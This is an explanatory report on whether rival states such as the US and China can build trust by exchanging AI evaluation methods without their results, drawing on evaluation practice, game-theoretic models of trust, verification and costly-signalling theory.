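# Does sharing AI evaluation methods, but not results, build trust between rival states?

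## What is shared, what is withheld, and the two views

On 10 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington expected to exchange with China "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The newspaper's account of his remarks does not mention sharing the results of these artificial intelligence (AI) tests.

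Governments test advanced AI systems largely to learn whether the systems could help someone do serious harm. Two rival governments that run such tests can explain their methods to each other while keeping their results secret. People disagree about whether this gives either side a reason to trust the other, and the answer depends a good deal on exactly what they share.

Friendly states already go further than exchanging methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union but not China, has a common guide to testing, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). According to Thurnherr's *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper about government AI safety institutes (AISIs), participants in the network's first meeting agreed to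 share results from domestic evaluations as well as methods, "as appropriate". The British and American institutes have also tested models together. In an exchange of methods between rivals, each side would test its own systems and give the other only a description of how it does so.

### From a task to a score

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do. Testers give the system a set of tasks under fixed conditions and score its answers or actions. The British government's AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, uses the word broadly, for any assessment of an advanced system's capabilities by a range of techniques. Many evaluations test ordinary abilities, such as answering graduate-level science questions. The ones that matter most between rival states test dangerous capabilities, which could cause severe harm, such as helping with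 biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

One of the institute's cyber tests is an example. For some years the institute has given models "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. Real attacks are longer, and an attacker has to chain dozens of steps across several machines. To measure how well models can do this, the institute built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and institute staff estimated that it would take human experts about 20 hours.

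In April 2026 the institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, on a model from the American company Anthropic. Testers allowed the model 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and ten attempts. It took over the whole network in three of them and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16, according to The Decoder. On the hardest of the shorter challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*.

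These numbers mean little without the test conditions. The model's performance kept improving up to the 100-million-token limit, so a tester with a tenth of the token budget would probably have recorded a lower score, and a tester with a larger budget a higher one. The ten attempts also matter, because a model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on another.

Evaluation methodology consists of the testers' terms, procedures, software, tasks, scoring rules and ways of drawing out performance. Findings are what a test shows about a particular system, including any dangerous capability. In the British case, the 32-step network, the budget and the counting of steps are methodology, while the three takeovers and the average of 22 are findings. The institute published both, which a government testing its own country's unreleased models for a rival's benefit would be much less likely to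 do.

### The layers of a method

A state can share some parts of its methodology and hold back others. Six layers run, roughly, from the least sensitive to the most.

Vocabulary is the least sensitive thing to share, but differences in it can cause confusion. Some testers use "benchmark" for what others call an "evaluation", and the American standards agency NIST says "performance optimisation" where the international network says "capability elicitation". The United States and China also differ in what they test. According to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), the closest thing in China to a dangerous-capability test was then a safety benchmark from CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry, which placed hazardous chemicals under "content security". A benchmark of that sort measures whether a model produces harmful text, not whether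 it makes a weapon easier to build than it would be without AI, so two governments could each announce that a model had passed and mean different things.

The next category is written procedures, which the network collectively calls a "protocol". They cover which tasks to include, how to word the prompts, how to query the model, and how to score its responses. Much of this is standard experimental practice. For instance, the network advises testers to divide their tasks into three separate sets: a handful for trying things out, about 70 to 80% for refining prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final run, which testers should not look at beforehand. Testers who refine their prompts on the same tasks they report on risk overstating what the model can do.

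Governments already publish many of their evaluation methods. NIST released *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* as draft guidance and invited public comment until the end of March 2026. The UK Government's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* is a public set of rules for people who build tests. The standard requires fully automatic scoring, and builders must show that a human or a leading model can complete at least one sample of the test.

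Test software sends tasks to the model, handles errors and logs what happens. The network recommends Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, both public, because a common program saves testers from each writing the same code and risking mistakes in it, and makes the test easier for others to repeat.

Task sets, the questions, puzzles or simulated environments that the model faces, are more sensitive. The network suggests that testers can keep questions or answers private, since a model that has trained on them may score higher than it would on unseen ones. Rivals have a second reason for caution. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that someone trying to build a system with a dangerous skill could use the test to measure progress towards it.

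Elicitation techniques are the methods testers use to get a system's best performance on a task. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several, including writing prompts that encourage a model to break a problem into parts, giving it a command line or internet access, having it produce many answers and picking the best, and setting several copies of it to criticise one another. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. Testers who skip this work may badly underestimate what a skilled attacker could get out of the same model. The techniques are sensitive because attackers can use them too.

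The last category is danger thresholds, the levels of capability at which a government or developer decides it has to act, perhaps by delaying a release. It is hard to say whether rivals should share these. Thurnherr thinks setting them may be a political decision that each jurisdiction might rightly want to keep for itself. Bucknall and colleagues include them among the topics for shared protocols, which they consider relatively safe for rivals to work on together. The two views may differ because thresholds can be more or less precise. A general statement that no one should release a model that would help a novice make a pathogen reveals very little, whereas a specific score on a named test is much closer to an evaluation result.

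Thurnherr reaches a similar ordering by asking whether each item contains companies' proprietary information and whether a leak would help someone build or misuse a more capable system. She would share evaluation standards and software by default, decide case by case on detailed methods, including tasks and elicitation techniques, and withhold the results of tests on unreleased models. She is writing about sharing among partner institutes, so a state dealing with a rival would presumably be stricter about every item. Bucknall and colleagues, including Thurnherr, do consider rivals. They judge protocols easier to cooperate on than infrastructure or evaluation methods, though they see little risk that general testing software such as Inspect would expose sensitive information.

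### Where method shades into finding

The table below shows the layers in the British network test. The threshold is invented for illustration, and the right-hand column is inferred.

| Layer | In the network-attack test | What a rival could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | What counts as a "step", an "attempt" or a "takeover" | Almost nothing |
| Written procedures | Ten attempts, 100 million tokens each, average steps as the score | How much the testers can afford to spend |
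| Test software | The program that runs the model and logs its actions | Little, if the program is public |
| Task set | The simulated network and its 32 steps | Which attacks worry the testers, and how hard a test they now need |
| Elicitation techniques | The prompts and tools that get a model furthest | How to get more out of its own models |
| Danger threshold | "Delay release if a model takes over the network in three attempts of ten" | What the testers think a model might soon do |
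| Findings | Three takeovers in ten attempts; 22 of 32 steps on average | What this model can do |

"Methodology only" could in principle cover every row except the last, but states are free to stop at a much earlier row. Bessent's phrase "best practices" most naturally fits the first two or three.

The other rows can still reveal something about the last one, however. The institute has built progressively harder cyber tests since 2023 to keep pace with the models. If it had shared its tasks but none of its scores, a rival who saw it move from short challenges to a 32-step attack could have guessed that the best models were completing the short ones, and by April 2026 that guess would have been right. The network's guide would also support this inference, because it warns testers who assess leading models against "saturated" tests, on which the strongest models all score too well for the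 results to distinguish them.

Elicitation records are even harder to split into methods and results. Testers find the right prompts by trying many on a real model, and the network asks them to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A state that shared the full record would be sharing findings, but if it deleted the effects, the rival would learn only what was tried. Some developers do not separate methods from results at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes a passage from one company's framework on what it may tell governments about a dangerous model, and the passage lists "details about the evaluation design" under evaluation results.

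### The stepping-stone view and the sceptical view

On the stepping-stone view, exchanging methods is valuable for what it makes possible later. Two states that test differently cannot compare results, because a score depends on the tasks, the budget and the scoring rules. With common methods, each state can interpret the other's results and build on them, a benefit that Bucknall and colleagues expect from cooperation on evaluation. Common methods also let a rival check results. If one state publishes a score for a model that the other can obtain, the other can run the same test and see whether the numbers agree. Practice at this, and the working relations it creates between officials, would help prepare both states for verification, which means checking a rival's claims or compliance without relying on its word. Thurnherr makes a related argument about partner institutes, expecting that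 trust established in practical forums could support more advanced collaboration. Someone can hold the stepping-stone view and still accept that the first exchange proves nothing about anyone's good faith.

The sceptical view comes from signalling theory, which economists and political scientists use to study how one party can learn what another privately knows or wants. In this case, each state has a type that others cannot observe. It is either trustworthy, meaning it would keep to an agreement, or untrustworthy, meaning it would exploit one. Its rival has to judge from its behaviour, which is informative only where the two types would act differently. A costly signal is an act that an untrustworthy state would lose too much by imitating. The sceptic argues that sharing testing methods is not a costly signal, because much of the material is already public and the state gives up no system,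 finding or freedom of action. An untrustworthy state would therefore share its methods as readily as a trustworthy one, perhaps more readily, since it would get the rival's methods in return and some credit for cooperating. The rival therefore learns nothing about the other state's intentions from the exchange and should keep its earlier opinion.

The two views could both be correct, because the sceptic's conclusion is about what the exchange reveals when it happens, and the stepping-stone view is about what it leads to. Which matters more for trust depends first on whether trust means confidence in a rival's intentions or confidence that one would notice if it cheated. The sceptic also has to assume that a state gives up nothing by sharing, which seems more likely to hold for vocabulary than for elicitation techniques. The stepping-stone view depends on its later steps, particularly on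 whether states that agree on methods go on to disclose results. Those steps can be tested against the record of the United States and the Soviet Union, which worked together on nuclear verification methods during the Cold War. The talks between Washington and Beijing are a more direct test, but their record is still short.

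## What trust between rival states means

To be confident of catching a rival cheating, a state must know what the rival can do and have tests that work. It could have both and still distrust the rival's intentions. People also use the word "trust" for bonds between individual scientists. Exchanging testing methods could strengthen any one of these without changing the others.

### Four things called trust

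Trust in intentions is a state's belief that a rival does not wish to exploit it and would rather keep an agreement than profit by breaking it. Such trust can exist without much knowledge. A British official could feel sure that Washington means Britain no harm without knowing what an unreleased American model can do, who tested it, or how.

This belief need not cover every subject. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that the United States bargains with China over specific disputes such as Taiwan while unsure whether China will use its growing power to uphold or challenge the rules of the international economy. An American official could likewise expect the worst of Beijing over Taiwan and still believe it sincerely wants to stop AI systems from helping terrorists make a pathogen.

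Knowledge of capabilities is confidence that you know what a rival can do. Chinese companies publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of many of their models, so an American tester can download one and find out what it can do without relying on any Chinese test or knowing any Chinese scientist. The tester learns nothing from this about whether Beijing would keep an agreement.

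Confidence in the instrument means believing that a test measures what its makers claim. A Chinese engineer could read the code of Inspect, Britain's AI evaluation software, run it on a Chinese model and conclude that it logs actions and counts steps correctly. The engineer would still not know how any secret American model had scored, or what Washington planned to do with that model.

Personal trust is trust between individuals. Two scientists who have worked together for years may show each other unpublished results, even though neither knows what the other's government is doing in secret or could stop it. Leaders can form such bonds too. The international relations scholar Nicholas Wheeler wrote a book about them, which van de Wetering reviewed in *Trusting Enemies* (2018). Donald Trump spoke of a "love affair" with the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un, but Kim kept his nuclear weapons.

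### Trust as a probability

The political scientist Andrew Kydd defines trust in a rival's intentions as the "belief that the other side prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting one's own cooperation", a definition that Wheeler (2008) quotes and criticises. The models in Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2007, first published 2005) treat this belief as a probability, so a state can trust its rival a little or a lot.

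Suppose two states promise each other to delay any model that crosses a danger threshold. Each can keep the promise (cooperate) or secretly break it (defect). The table gives invented payoffs for a trustworthy state, with higher numbers for outcomes it prefers.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy state cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Trustworthy state defects | 2 | 1 |

For an untrustworthy state, the 3 and the 2 are swapped, because it would most like to break the promise while its rival keeps it. It does better by defecting whatever the rival does. The trustworthy state's best choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the rival cooperating. Cooperating then gives the state 3*p* on average, while defecting gives it 2 with probability *p* and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + *p*. Cooperating is at least as good when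 3*p* ≥ 1 + *p*, which means *p* must be at least 1/2.

If a broken promise does more damage, so that a state that cooperates while its rival defects gets −4 instead of 0, its average from cooperating becomes 3*p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 7*p* − 4. Its average from defecting is still 1 + *p*, so cooperating is now better only if *p* is above 5/6. A state that puts the chance of its rival cooperating at 70% would keep its promise in the first case and break it in the second, although its opinion of its rival is the same in both.

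In general the bar is *L* / (*L* + *G*), where *L* is what the state loses by cooperating rather than defecting when its rival defects, and *G* is what it gains by cooperating rather than defecting when its rival cooperates. *L* is 1 in the first case and 5 in the second, and *G* is 1 in both. Multiplying every payoff by ten does not move the bar, so high stakes alone do not make cooperation harder. Cooperation gets harder when the damage from misplaced trust grows faster than the benefit of well-placed trust. This is probably true of agreements about dangerous capabilities, since a state that held back while its rival secretly built a much better tool for cyberattacks might find it very hard to recover. If *L* were 99 times *G*, the state would need to be 99% sure that its rival would cooperate.

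Better knowledge of capabilities can therefore make cooperation harder. When a state learns that its rival's best model can take over a corporate network, its estimate of *L* rises, and so does the bar, even if it thinks no worse of the rival's intentions. At the other extreme, swapping glossaries of testing terms exposes almost nothing. If *L* for handing over a glossary and getting nothing useful back were only 0.1, with *G* still at 1, the bar would be 1/11, or about 9%. A state could join such an exchange even if it thought the odds were ten to one that the rival would give nothing in return, so its joining would be very weak evidence of trust.

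Even a trustworthy rival may defect out of fear, which lowers *p*, the chance that the rival will cooperate. If two trustworthy states each think the other only 40% likely to be trustworthy, both defect in the first version of the game, and each sees its fears confirmed. Scholars call this the security dilemma. Two states certain of each other's trustworthiness would also defect if each expected the other to. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, follow Kydd in setting that last outcome aside, since states that trust each other and would both gain from cooperating are unlikely to settle on it. But the 40% case is realistic enough, and it means that a trustworthy government deciding whether to trust its rival also has to worry about whether its rival trusts it.

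More trust is not always better, either. Kydd argues that most of the mistrust in the Cold War was justified, because the Soviet Union was not trustworthy. Offensive realists, who see competition for power as inescapable, go much further and hold that states must act as if the other side were certainly hostile, which in the example means treating *p* as 0 whatever the evidence. A state whose honest estimate is above the bar does worse by following this advice. Kydd also thinks that trustworthy states can raise each other's estimates. The central result of *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) is that they can do this if they will take more risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states will.

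### Accounts that go beyond calculation

Nobody can tell a government whether the figure is 70% or 85%. Krueger, Grüning and Aizenberg, who study trust between individuals, stress that the probability of the other person reciprocating is unknown and can only be roughly estimated. Evans and Krueger (2017), in *Ambiguity and expectation-neglect in dilemmas of interpersonal trust*, examined why people give little weight to the odds of reciprocity when they decide whether to trust. The odds had more influence when participants received them as objective probabilities, and more again when those probabilities were precise. Officials almost never get precise probabilities about a rival's intentions. If they decide as the people in these experiments did, moving their estimate by ten points might not change their decision.

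Kydd's account is still useful despite this, mainly for showing what raises or lowers the bar, and a state does not need an exact figure to see that the bar has moved. Wheeler's objection is more basic and comes from the philosopher Martin Hollis, who argued that pure egoists can never pass up a beneficial chance to exploit others. On this view, trust requires people who are willing to give up their own satisfaction. Kydd's trustworthy state gives up nothing, since it gets 3 from cooperating and would get only 2 from cheating.

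Kydd could answer that the payoffs may already include whatever a state cares about, such as honour or its rival's welfare. But the two accounts still differ when circumstances change. Suppose a breakthrough makes cheating worth 4 to a state that used to value it at 2. By Kydd's definition, the state is no longer trustworthy. Wheeler's trustworthy partner would keep its word anyway, so a rival would have been right to rely on it. The difference matters a good deal for AI, where a state's advantage could grow quickly. Yoder, who works within the calculating tradition, similarly worries that a rising power's good behaviour under constraint may be little guide to what it will do once the constraints loosen.

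For Wheeler, then, a state would give good evidence of trustworthiness by passing up a gain it could safely have taken. If Chinese testers found that an American test missed a whole class of cyberattack, telling the Americans would be such evidence, because keeping quiet would have left a gap in American defences that China could use. Sending a list of best practices would not count as evidence of this kind.

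In *Building Trust*, Hoffman argues that governments fear domination by outsiders and political competition at home. He says trusting relationships emerge when agreements protect governments from both, by guaranteeing them a voice in joint decisions and offering concessions that placate domestic opponents. One of his cases is the formation of the United States. His account is closer to Kydd's than Wheeler's is, because its governments still guard against the worst, and their trust grows out of that protection. To judge whether Washington and Beijing were building trust over AI testing, a follower of Hoffman would ask whether each had a guaranteed say in what the two sides tested and how, and whether each leader could defend the arrangement to critics at home.

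Rathbun, in *Trust in International Cooperation*, argues that trust comes before agreements. He thinks some people are readier than others to believe that outsiders will behave well, and that this disposition shapes which institutions a country will join. His evidence is that Democrats gave more support than Republicans to a genuinely multilateral League of Nations, United Nations and NATO, and he regards the bipartisan consensus after the Second World War as a myth. Both parties faced the same foreign countries, so information about those countries cannot easily explain the gap. The parties may have put different values on the outcomes, which Kydd's arithmetic could accommodate. If Rathbun is right, though, the same Chinese offer to exchange testing methods could look promising to one American administration and like a trap to the next.

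*Renewing the Study of Trust in World Politics*, an introductory essay to a set of articles, treats trust as a property of a relationship, with feeling and reasoning as two parts of the same thing. On this view, a trusting relationship creates expectations about how the parties ought to behave. A broken promise would be a good place to look for this kind of trust, because a state that had only estimated its rival's behaviour would lower its estimate, while a state in a trusting relationship would feel wronged and say so.

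These accounts disagree about where trust comes from, but under all of them, cooperation alone is not enough to infer it. In *Trust and Hedging in International Relations*, Stiles studied several centuries of dealings between Europe's microstates and their partners and found that most of these tiny countries hedge, agreeing only to arrangements with safeguards such as opt-out clauses. If states hedge even with neighbours they have lived beside for centuries, an arrangement between rivals that either could leave at any moment is weak evidence of trust.

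### Whether verification replaces trust

Verification lets a state cooperate with a rival whose intentions it doubts. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) contrast verified agreements with ones based on trust alone. They think strong verification is crucial whether the motto is "trust but verify" or "distrust and verify".

A numerical example shows the case for replacing trust with inspection. In the harsher version of the game, a betrayed state gets −4. If inspectors have an 80% chance of catching a cheat early enough for the other side to stop cooperating and get 1, cooperating with a cheat gives an average payoff of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0. This is the same payoff as in the milder version, so the bar for cooperating drops from 5/6 back to 1/2. Inspection also changes an untrustworthy rival's incentives. If the rival gets 3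 from cheating undetected and 1 when caught, cheating gives it 1.4 on average, less than the 2 it gets when both sides keep the agreement. It would keep its promise as long as it expected the other side to do the same, without having become any more trustworthy.

Some negotiators would be content to cooperate without trust. E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?* discusses Ehud Barak, the Israeli prime minister who negotiated with the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, and for whom trust was elusive and almost undesirable. According to the essay, Barak reasoned that Israel was unlikely ever to be certain of Arafat's intentions, and that unjustified trust would have left it open to exploitation. A negotiator who thinks this way wants terms that would hold up even if the other side were as bad as he feared. Some philosophers would add that verification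 is the opposite of trust by definition, because trusting people means not taking precautions against them.

Verification itself needs several kinds of trust to get started, most obviously confidence in the instrument. If the state in the example thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival has found a way to fool the inspectors completely, the chance of catching a cheat falls from 80% to 56%, and the bar goes back up to about 69%. Tests of AI models are particularly exposed to this problem. Scher and Thiergart list what a state would have to establish before it could rely on an evaluation of a rival's model: that it was testing the right model, that the process was secure for both sides, and that the evaluation was effective. Secure hardware could help with the first two by running only code that both sides had approved, without revealing either side's secrets, but they doubt that existing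 chips could withstand a well-resourced state. They are more pessimistic about effectiveness, because the science of evaluations is at such an early stage that many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible to verify even with perfect security.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that verifying many AI agreements is likely feasible even soon, but only with substantial political will and some participation from the countries under inspection. Physical visits to data centres can substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Other methods require more cooperation. To check what a data centre has been doing, for instance, a verifier might re-run part of its declared work in a facility that both sides believed would not leak sensitive information. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". Yoder observes that the cooperative acts open to a state often increase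 its own vulnerability, and admitting inspectors is a clear example because the host risks giving away secrets. Agreeing to verification therefore itself requires some trust, though less for one visit to one site than for letting a rival re-run a state's most secret work.

Verification also does not entirely remove the need to judge what the rival wants. The inspectors in the example deter a rival that values successful cheating at 3. If the rival valued it at 10, perhaps because it expected a decisive military lead, cheating would be worth 2.8 on average at the same 80% detection rate, and it would cheat. So unless detection is close to certain, the state needs some idea of how badly its rival wants to break the agreement.

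On balance, verification replaces much of the trust that states would otherwise need in each other's intentions, though it cannot begin without a little. Much of the trust they still need is in the verification instrument itself. Rathbun and Hoffman would probably disagree about whether trust or verification comes first. On Rathbun's account, trusting governments would set up verification and suspicious ones would refuse it, whereas on Hoffman's, the protection of verification comes first and could lead a suspicious government to trust.

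### Real trust

From here on, "real trust" means that a state believes its rival does not wish to exploit it, has evidence for that belief, and because of it accepts a risk it would otherwise refuse. The definition requires evidence because belief without it would have been dangerous in cases like Barak's. It requires risk because states will hedge even with partners they know well and will exchange glossaries with almost anyone.

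This definition adds a test of behaviour to Kydd's. It leaves out Wheeler's further requirement that a trustworthy state give up its own advantage, since outsiders can rarely tell whether a government kept a promise out of principle or self-interest. This report treats knowledge of capabilities, confidence in the instrument and personal trust as separate concepts. Two governments could gain all three from working together on AI tests, and find them very useful, without changing their opinion of each other's intentions.

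## Why a costless act may say nothing about intentions

The sceptic's reasoning, that an act reveals nothing if an untrustworthy government would do it just as readily, comes from labour economics. In 1973 Michael Spence published a model of a job market in which employers cannot see how productive an applicant is. In a simple version, productive workers are worth 2 to an employer and the rest are worth 1. Education does not raise anyone's productivity, but productive workers find it half as hard, so one unit costs them 0.5 and costs the others 1. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Those units would cost a less productive worker 1.5 to earn 1 more, so he leaves school. They cost a productive worker only 0.75, so she stays, and employers can tell the two apart. If employers asked for just half a unit, it would cost the less productive worker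 only 0.5 to earn 1 more, so everyone would get it and employers would learn nothing from it.

The political scientist James Fearon applied the idea to relations between states in 1997. He studied threats, where a government that would fight wants its rival to know that it is not bluffing. Promises raise a similar problem. To show that it would keep an agreement on AI, a government has to do something that a government planning to break the agreement would not do. To the sceptic, sending a list of best practices for testing AI models is like getting half a unit of education, because either government could easily do it.

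### What a rival learns when the methods arrive

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the sceptic's argument precise. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 0.4 chance that Beijing is trustworthy. Suppose also that Beijing would share its testing methods with probability 0.9, whether or not it is trustworthy. The chance that Beijing is trustworthy and shares is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the chance that it is untrustworthy and shares is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. After Beijing shares its methods, Washington should still put the chance that it is trustworthy at 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.54) = 0.4.

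Now suppose that an untrustworthy government would share with probability 0.6, perhaps because it worries that shared tests might expose a hidden programme. The chance that Beijing is untrustworthy and shares falls to 0.36, and Washington's belief that Beijing is trustworthy, after receiving the methods, rises to 0.36 / 0.72 = 0.5. A refusal would also be informative. A trustworthy government refuses with probability 0.1 and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.4, so Washington's belief after a refusal is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.24), or about 0.14.

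A belief of 0.5 that the rival is trustworthy would be just enough for cooperating in the milder version of the promise game, but the harsher version required 5/6. A belief of 0.4 means odds of 2:3, and 5/6 means odds of 5:1, which are 7.5 times as high. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two types' chances of doing the act, so Washington would need to see something that a trustworthy government is 7.5 times as likely to do as an untrustworthy one. If trustworthy governments share their methods 90% of the time, untrustworthy ones would have to share theirs no more than 12% of the time, which is hard to believe when the methods are a list of best practices.

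Several weak signals could add up to a strong one if each were independent of the others, but repeated sharing almost certainly would not be. In the example with 0.9 and 0.6, sharing is 1.5 times more likely from a trustworthy government, so five independent exchanges would multiply the odds that a government is trustworthy by about 7.6, which is just enough. But an untrustworthy government that has shared its methods once, found that it did no harm and received some credit for it will probably share them again. The second exchange would then be nearly as likely from either type of government, so it would add very little evidence.

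A rival's refusal to share evaluation methods can be informative even when sharing them is not. Suppose Washington puts the probability that a rival is trustworthy at 0.40, and that trustworthy governments share 99% of the time and untrustworthy ones 95% of the time. Sharing then raises that probability only to 0.41, while a refusal lowers it to about 0.12. Washington would still have to rule out innocent reasons for refusing, such as a quarrel over tariffs.

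All these probabilities are invented. In practice, officials can only reason about what each type of government would gain and lose by sharing, so most of the signalling literature is about costs.

### Four ways to pay for credibility

Fearon described two kinds of costly signal, and *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) added two more. Quek sorts costs by when the state incurs them and by whether its later conduct changes their size. The last column of the table shows how this scheme applies to an exchange of testing methods.

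| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does its later conduct matter? | Example | In a methods exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Building a nuclear base abroad to show that one would defend the host | Staff time to write up and translate the methods |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment that voters or allies would punish a leader for abandoning | Embarrassment, if it publicly promised to use the shared tests and did not |
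| Installment | Later | No | Maintaining the base | A standing team, regular meetings, updates to the tests |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, it gets some of the money back if it keeps its word | Building bomb shelters, which pay off if the state does fight | Rebuilding its own tests to a common standard, which pays off mainly if the two sides go on to compare results |

The sunk cost of a methods exchange is tiny by the standards of international politics. Quek estimates that the United States spends about $260 million a year to maintain one nuclear base in Europe. A few dozen officials and engineers meeting twice a year would cost a small fraction of that, and a government could afford it whatever its intentions. A state can also stop paying installments, and a rival who expects it to stop should discount them in advance.

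CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the same four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It counts public commitments to test and evaluate models as tying hands, large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs, sustained verification techniques as installment costs, and investments in more interpretable models as reducible costs. All of these go beyond telling a rival how one's tests work. A government that explains its methods has not promised to use them. It has probably built its testing facilities for its own purposes, and a rival would learn little about its intentions from that spending, because an untrustworthy government also wants to know what its models can do.

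Reducible costs look the most promising in the table, but the logic of bomb shelters does not apply neatly to promises. A state that has built shelters would suffer less in a war, so its threat to fight becomes more believable. For a promise to become more believable in the same way, the state has to recover its costs by cooperating. A government that converted its whole testing system to a common standard would have some reason to keep cooperating, since otherwise it would have wasted the money. But if the new tests were also better than the old ones, it would benefit from them even if it stopped cooperating.

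Quek tested whether people respond to these costs as theorists suppose. In December 2017 he recruited 1,707 American adults online and gave each person one of four versions of the same story, in which Country X threatens to go to war unless Country Z leaves a disputed territory. Each version described one kind of cost, and the cost was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ran up to "extremely costly". Respondents rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). Their average ratings were as follows.

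| Kind of cost | Costless | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four kinds, a low cost was no more convincing than no cost at all. Average ratings were slightly lower, though the differences were small enough to be chance. Reducible costs were the exception, with ratings rising with each increase in cost. Fearon had suspected that a small cost might not help, arguing that a half-hearted signal may show that the sender is unwilling to send a bigger one. If the same holds for promises, a government that spends a little on a methods exchange when it could have spent a lot might be no more convincing than one that simply makes a speech.

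The first column is a reason for caution. Quek randomly assigned people to the four versions and told everyone in that column that the threat had cost nothing, yet the average ratings for the four versions ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording alone seems to have changed ratings more than raising the cost from none to high did, for every kind of cost except reducible costs. All of Quek's respondents were also judging a threat. Theorists often assume that promises work the same way in reverse, but Yoder argues that they do not.

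### Why an aggressive state would pay too

A government that might soon become much stronger than its rivals has extra difficulty reassuring them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider the case of the United States developing AI powerful enough to give it a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way on everything that matters, indefinitely. They doubt that AI will make this possible. But a rival that feared this outcome might attack first, so the United States has an interest in showing that it would not use such an advantage to threaten other countries' survival.

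The argument against sunk costs is that an aggressive government has more to gain from looking restrained than a restrained one does. Suppose that avoiding a preventive attack is worth 10 to either type, and that an aggressive government expects to gain another 40 by dominating its rivals later. The restrained government would spend up to 10 to look restrained, and the aggressive one would spend up to 50. Making the signal more expensive would therefore deter the restrained government first. Installment costs have the same problem, because the state pays them whatever it does with its advantage. Education could work as a signal in Spence's job market because it was harder for the workers whom employers wanted to screen out.

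Penalties that fall only on a state that breaks its word work differently. If the aggressive government faced a penalty of 45 for dominating its rivals, it would no longer want to do so. The rivals still would not know which type of government they faced, but they would have less reason to care. Martin (2010) remarks in *International Institutions* that scholars have often confused revealing what a state is like with committing it to behave in a certain way. A methods exchange does neither very well, though it would be easier to add a commitment to the exchange than to make it reveal what a state is like.

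Such penalties may look substantial today but trivial to a state that has since become far richer and stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. A government that breaks its promises usually loses the goodwill of countries it will need later. A country with a decisive advantage might no longer need them, and its voters might not mind a broken promise to a foreign adversary if it worked out in their favour. Patell and Guest think the damage to its reputation would not be zero even then, but would probably be too small to reassure anyone by itself.

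This is an extreme form of Yoder's worry about rising powers. His example is China, which in the early 2000s had not yet shown any significant desire to revise the international order. But even a China that intended to revise it would have cooperated then, to avoid provoking the United States into holding back its growth. The United States responded by hedging. With AI, either country could be the rising power, or could think that the other was.

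Patell and Guest's other worry, the type-shift problem, is that a state's intentions can change. Signalling models usually treat a state's type as fixed, but elections, purges and retirements replace decision-makers, and those who stay may want different things once they have more power. Even if Washington correctly concluded from a methods exchange in 2026 that China's leaders meant well, it would still have to guess who would be in charge when the first really dangerous system arrived, and what they would want.

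These problems are worst in the extreme case, but Patell and Guest stress that rivals may be much less certain that they face it. Suppose Beijing thought it 50% likely that a decisive advantage was possible, 50% likely that the United States would then get one, and 40% likely that Washington would then use it against China's survival. The overall risk would be 10%. If Beijing would consider a preventive attack only when the risk was above 8%, lowering the 40% to 30% would be enough to prevent one, because the overall risk would fall to 7.5%. By Bayes' rule, an act would lower it that far if it were about 1.6 times as likely to come from a restrained government as from an aggressive one. On these invented numbers, a fairly weak signal could keep Beijing from considering an attack.

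Patell and Guest regard diplomacy as mostly cheap talk, but they still see uses for it. Officials who emphasise the same goals year after year give a rival some evidence, though "noisy", of what their government wants. They can also draw attention to interests the two sides share, such as eradicating disease. Regular contact lets each side check whether the other's aims have changed and whether its own assurances are convincing. Diplomats also need channels and working relationships before they can negotiate anything costlier. Patell and Guest conclude that diplomacy should accompany stronger measures and cannot reassure a rival on its own.

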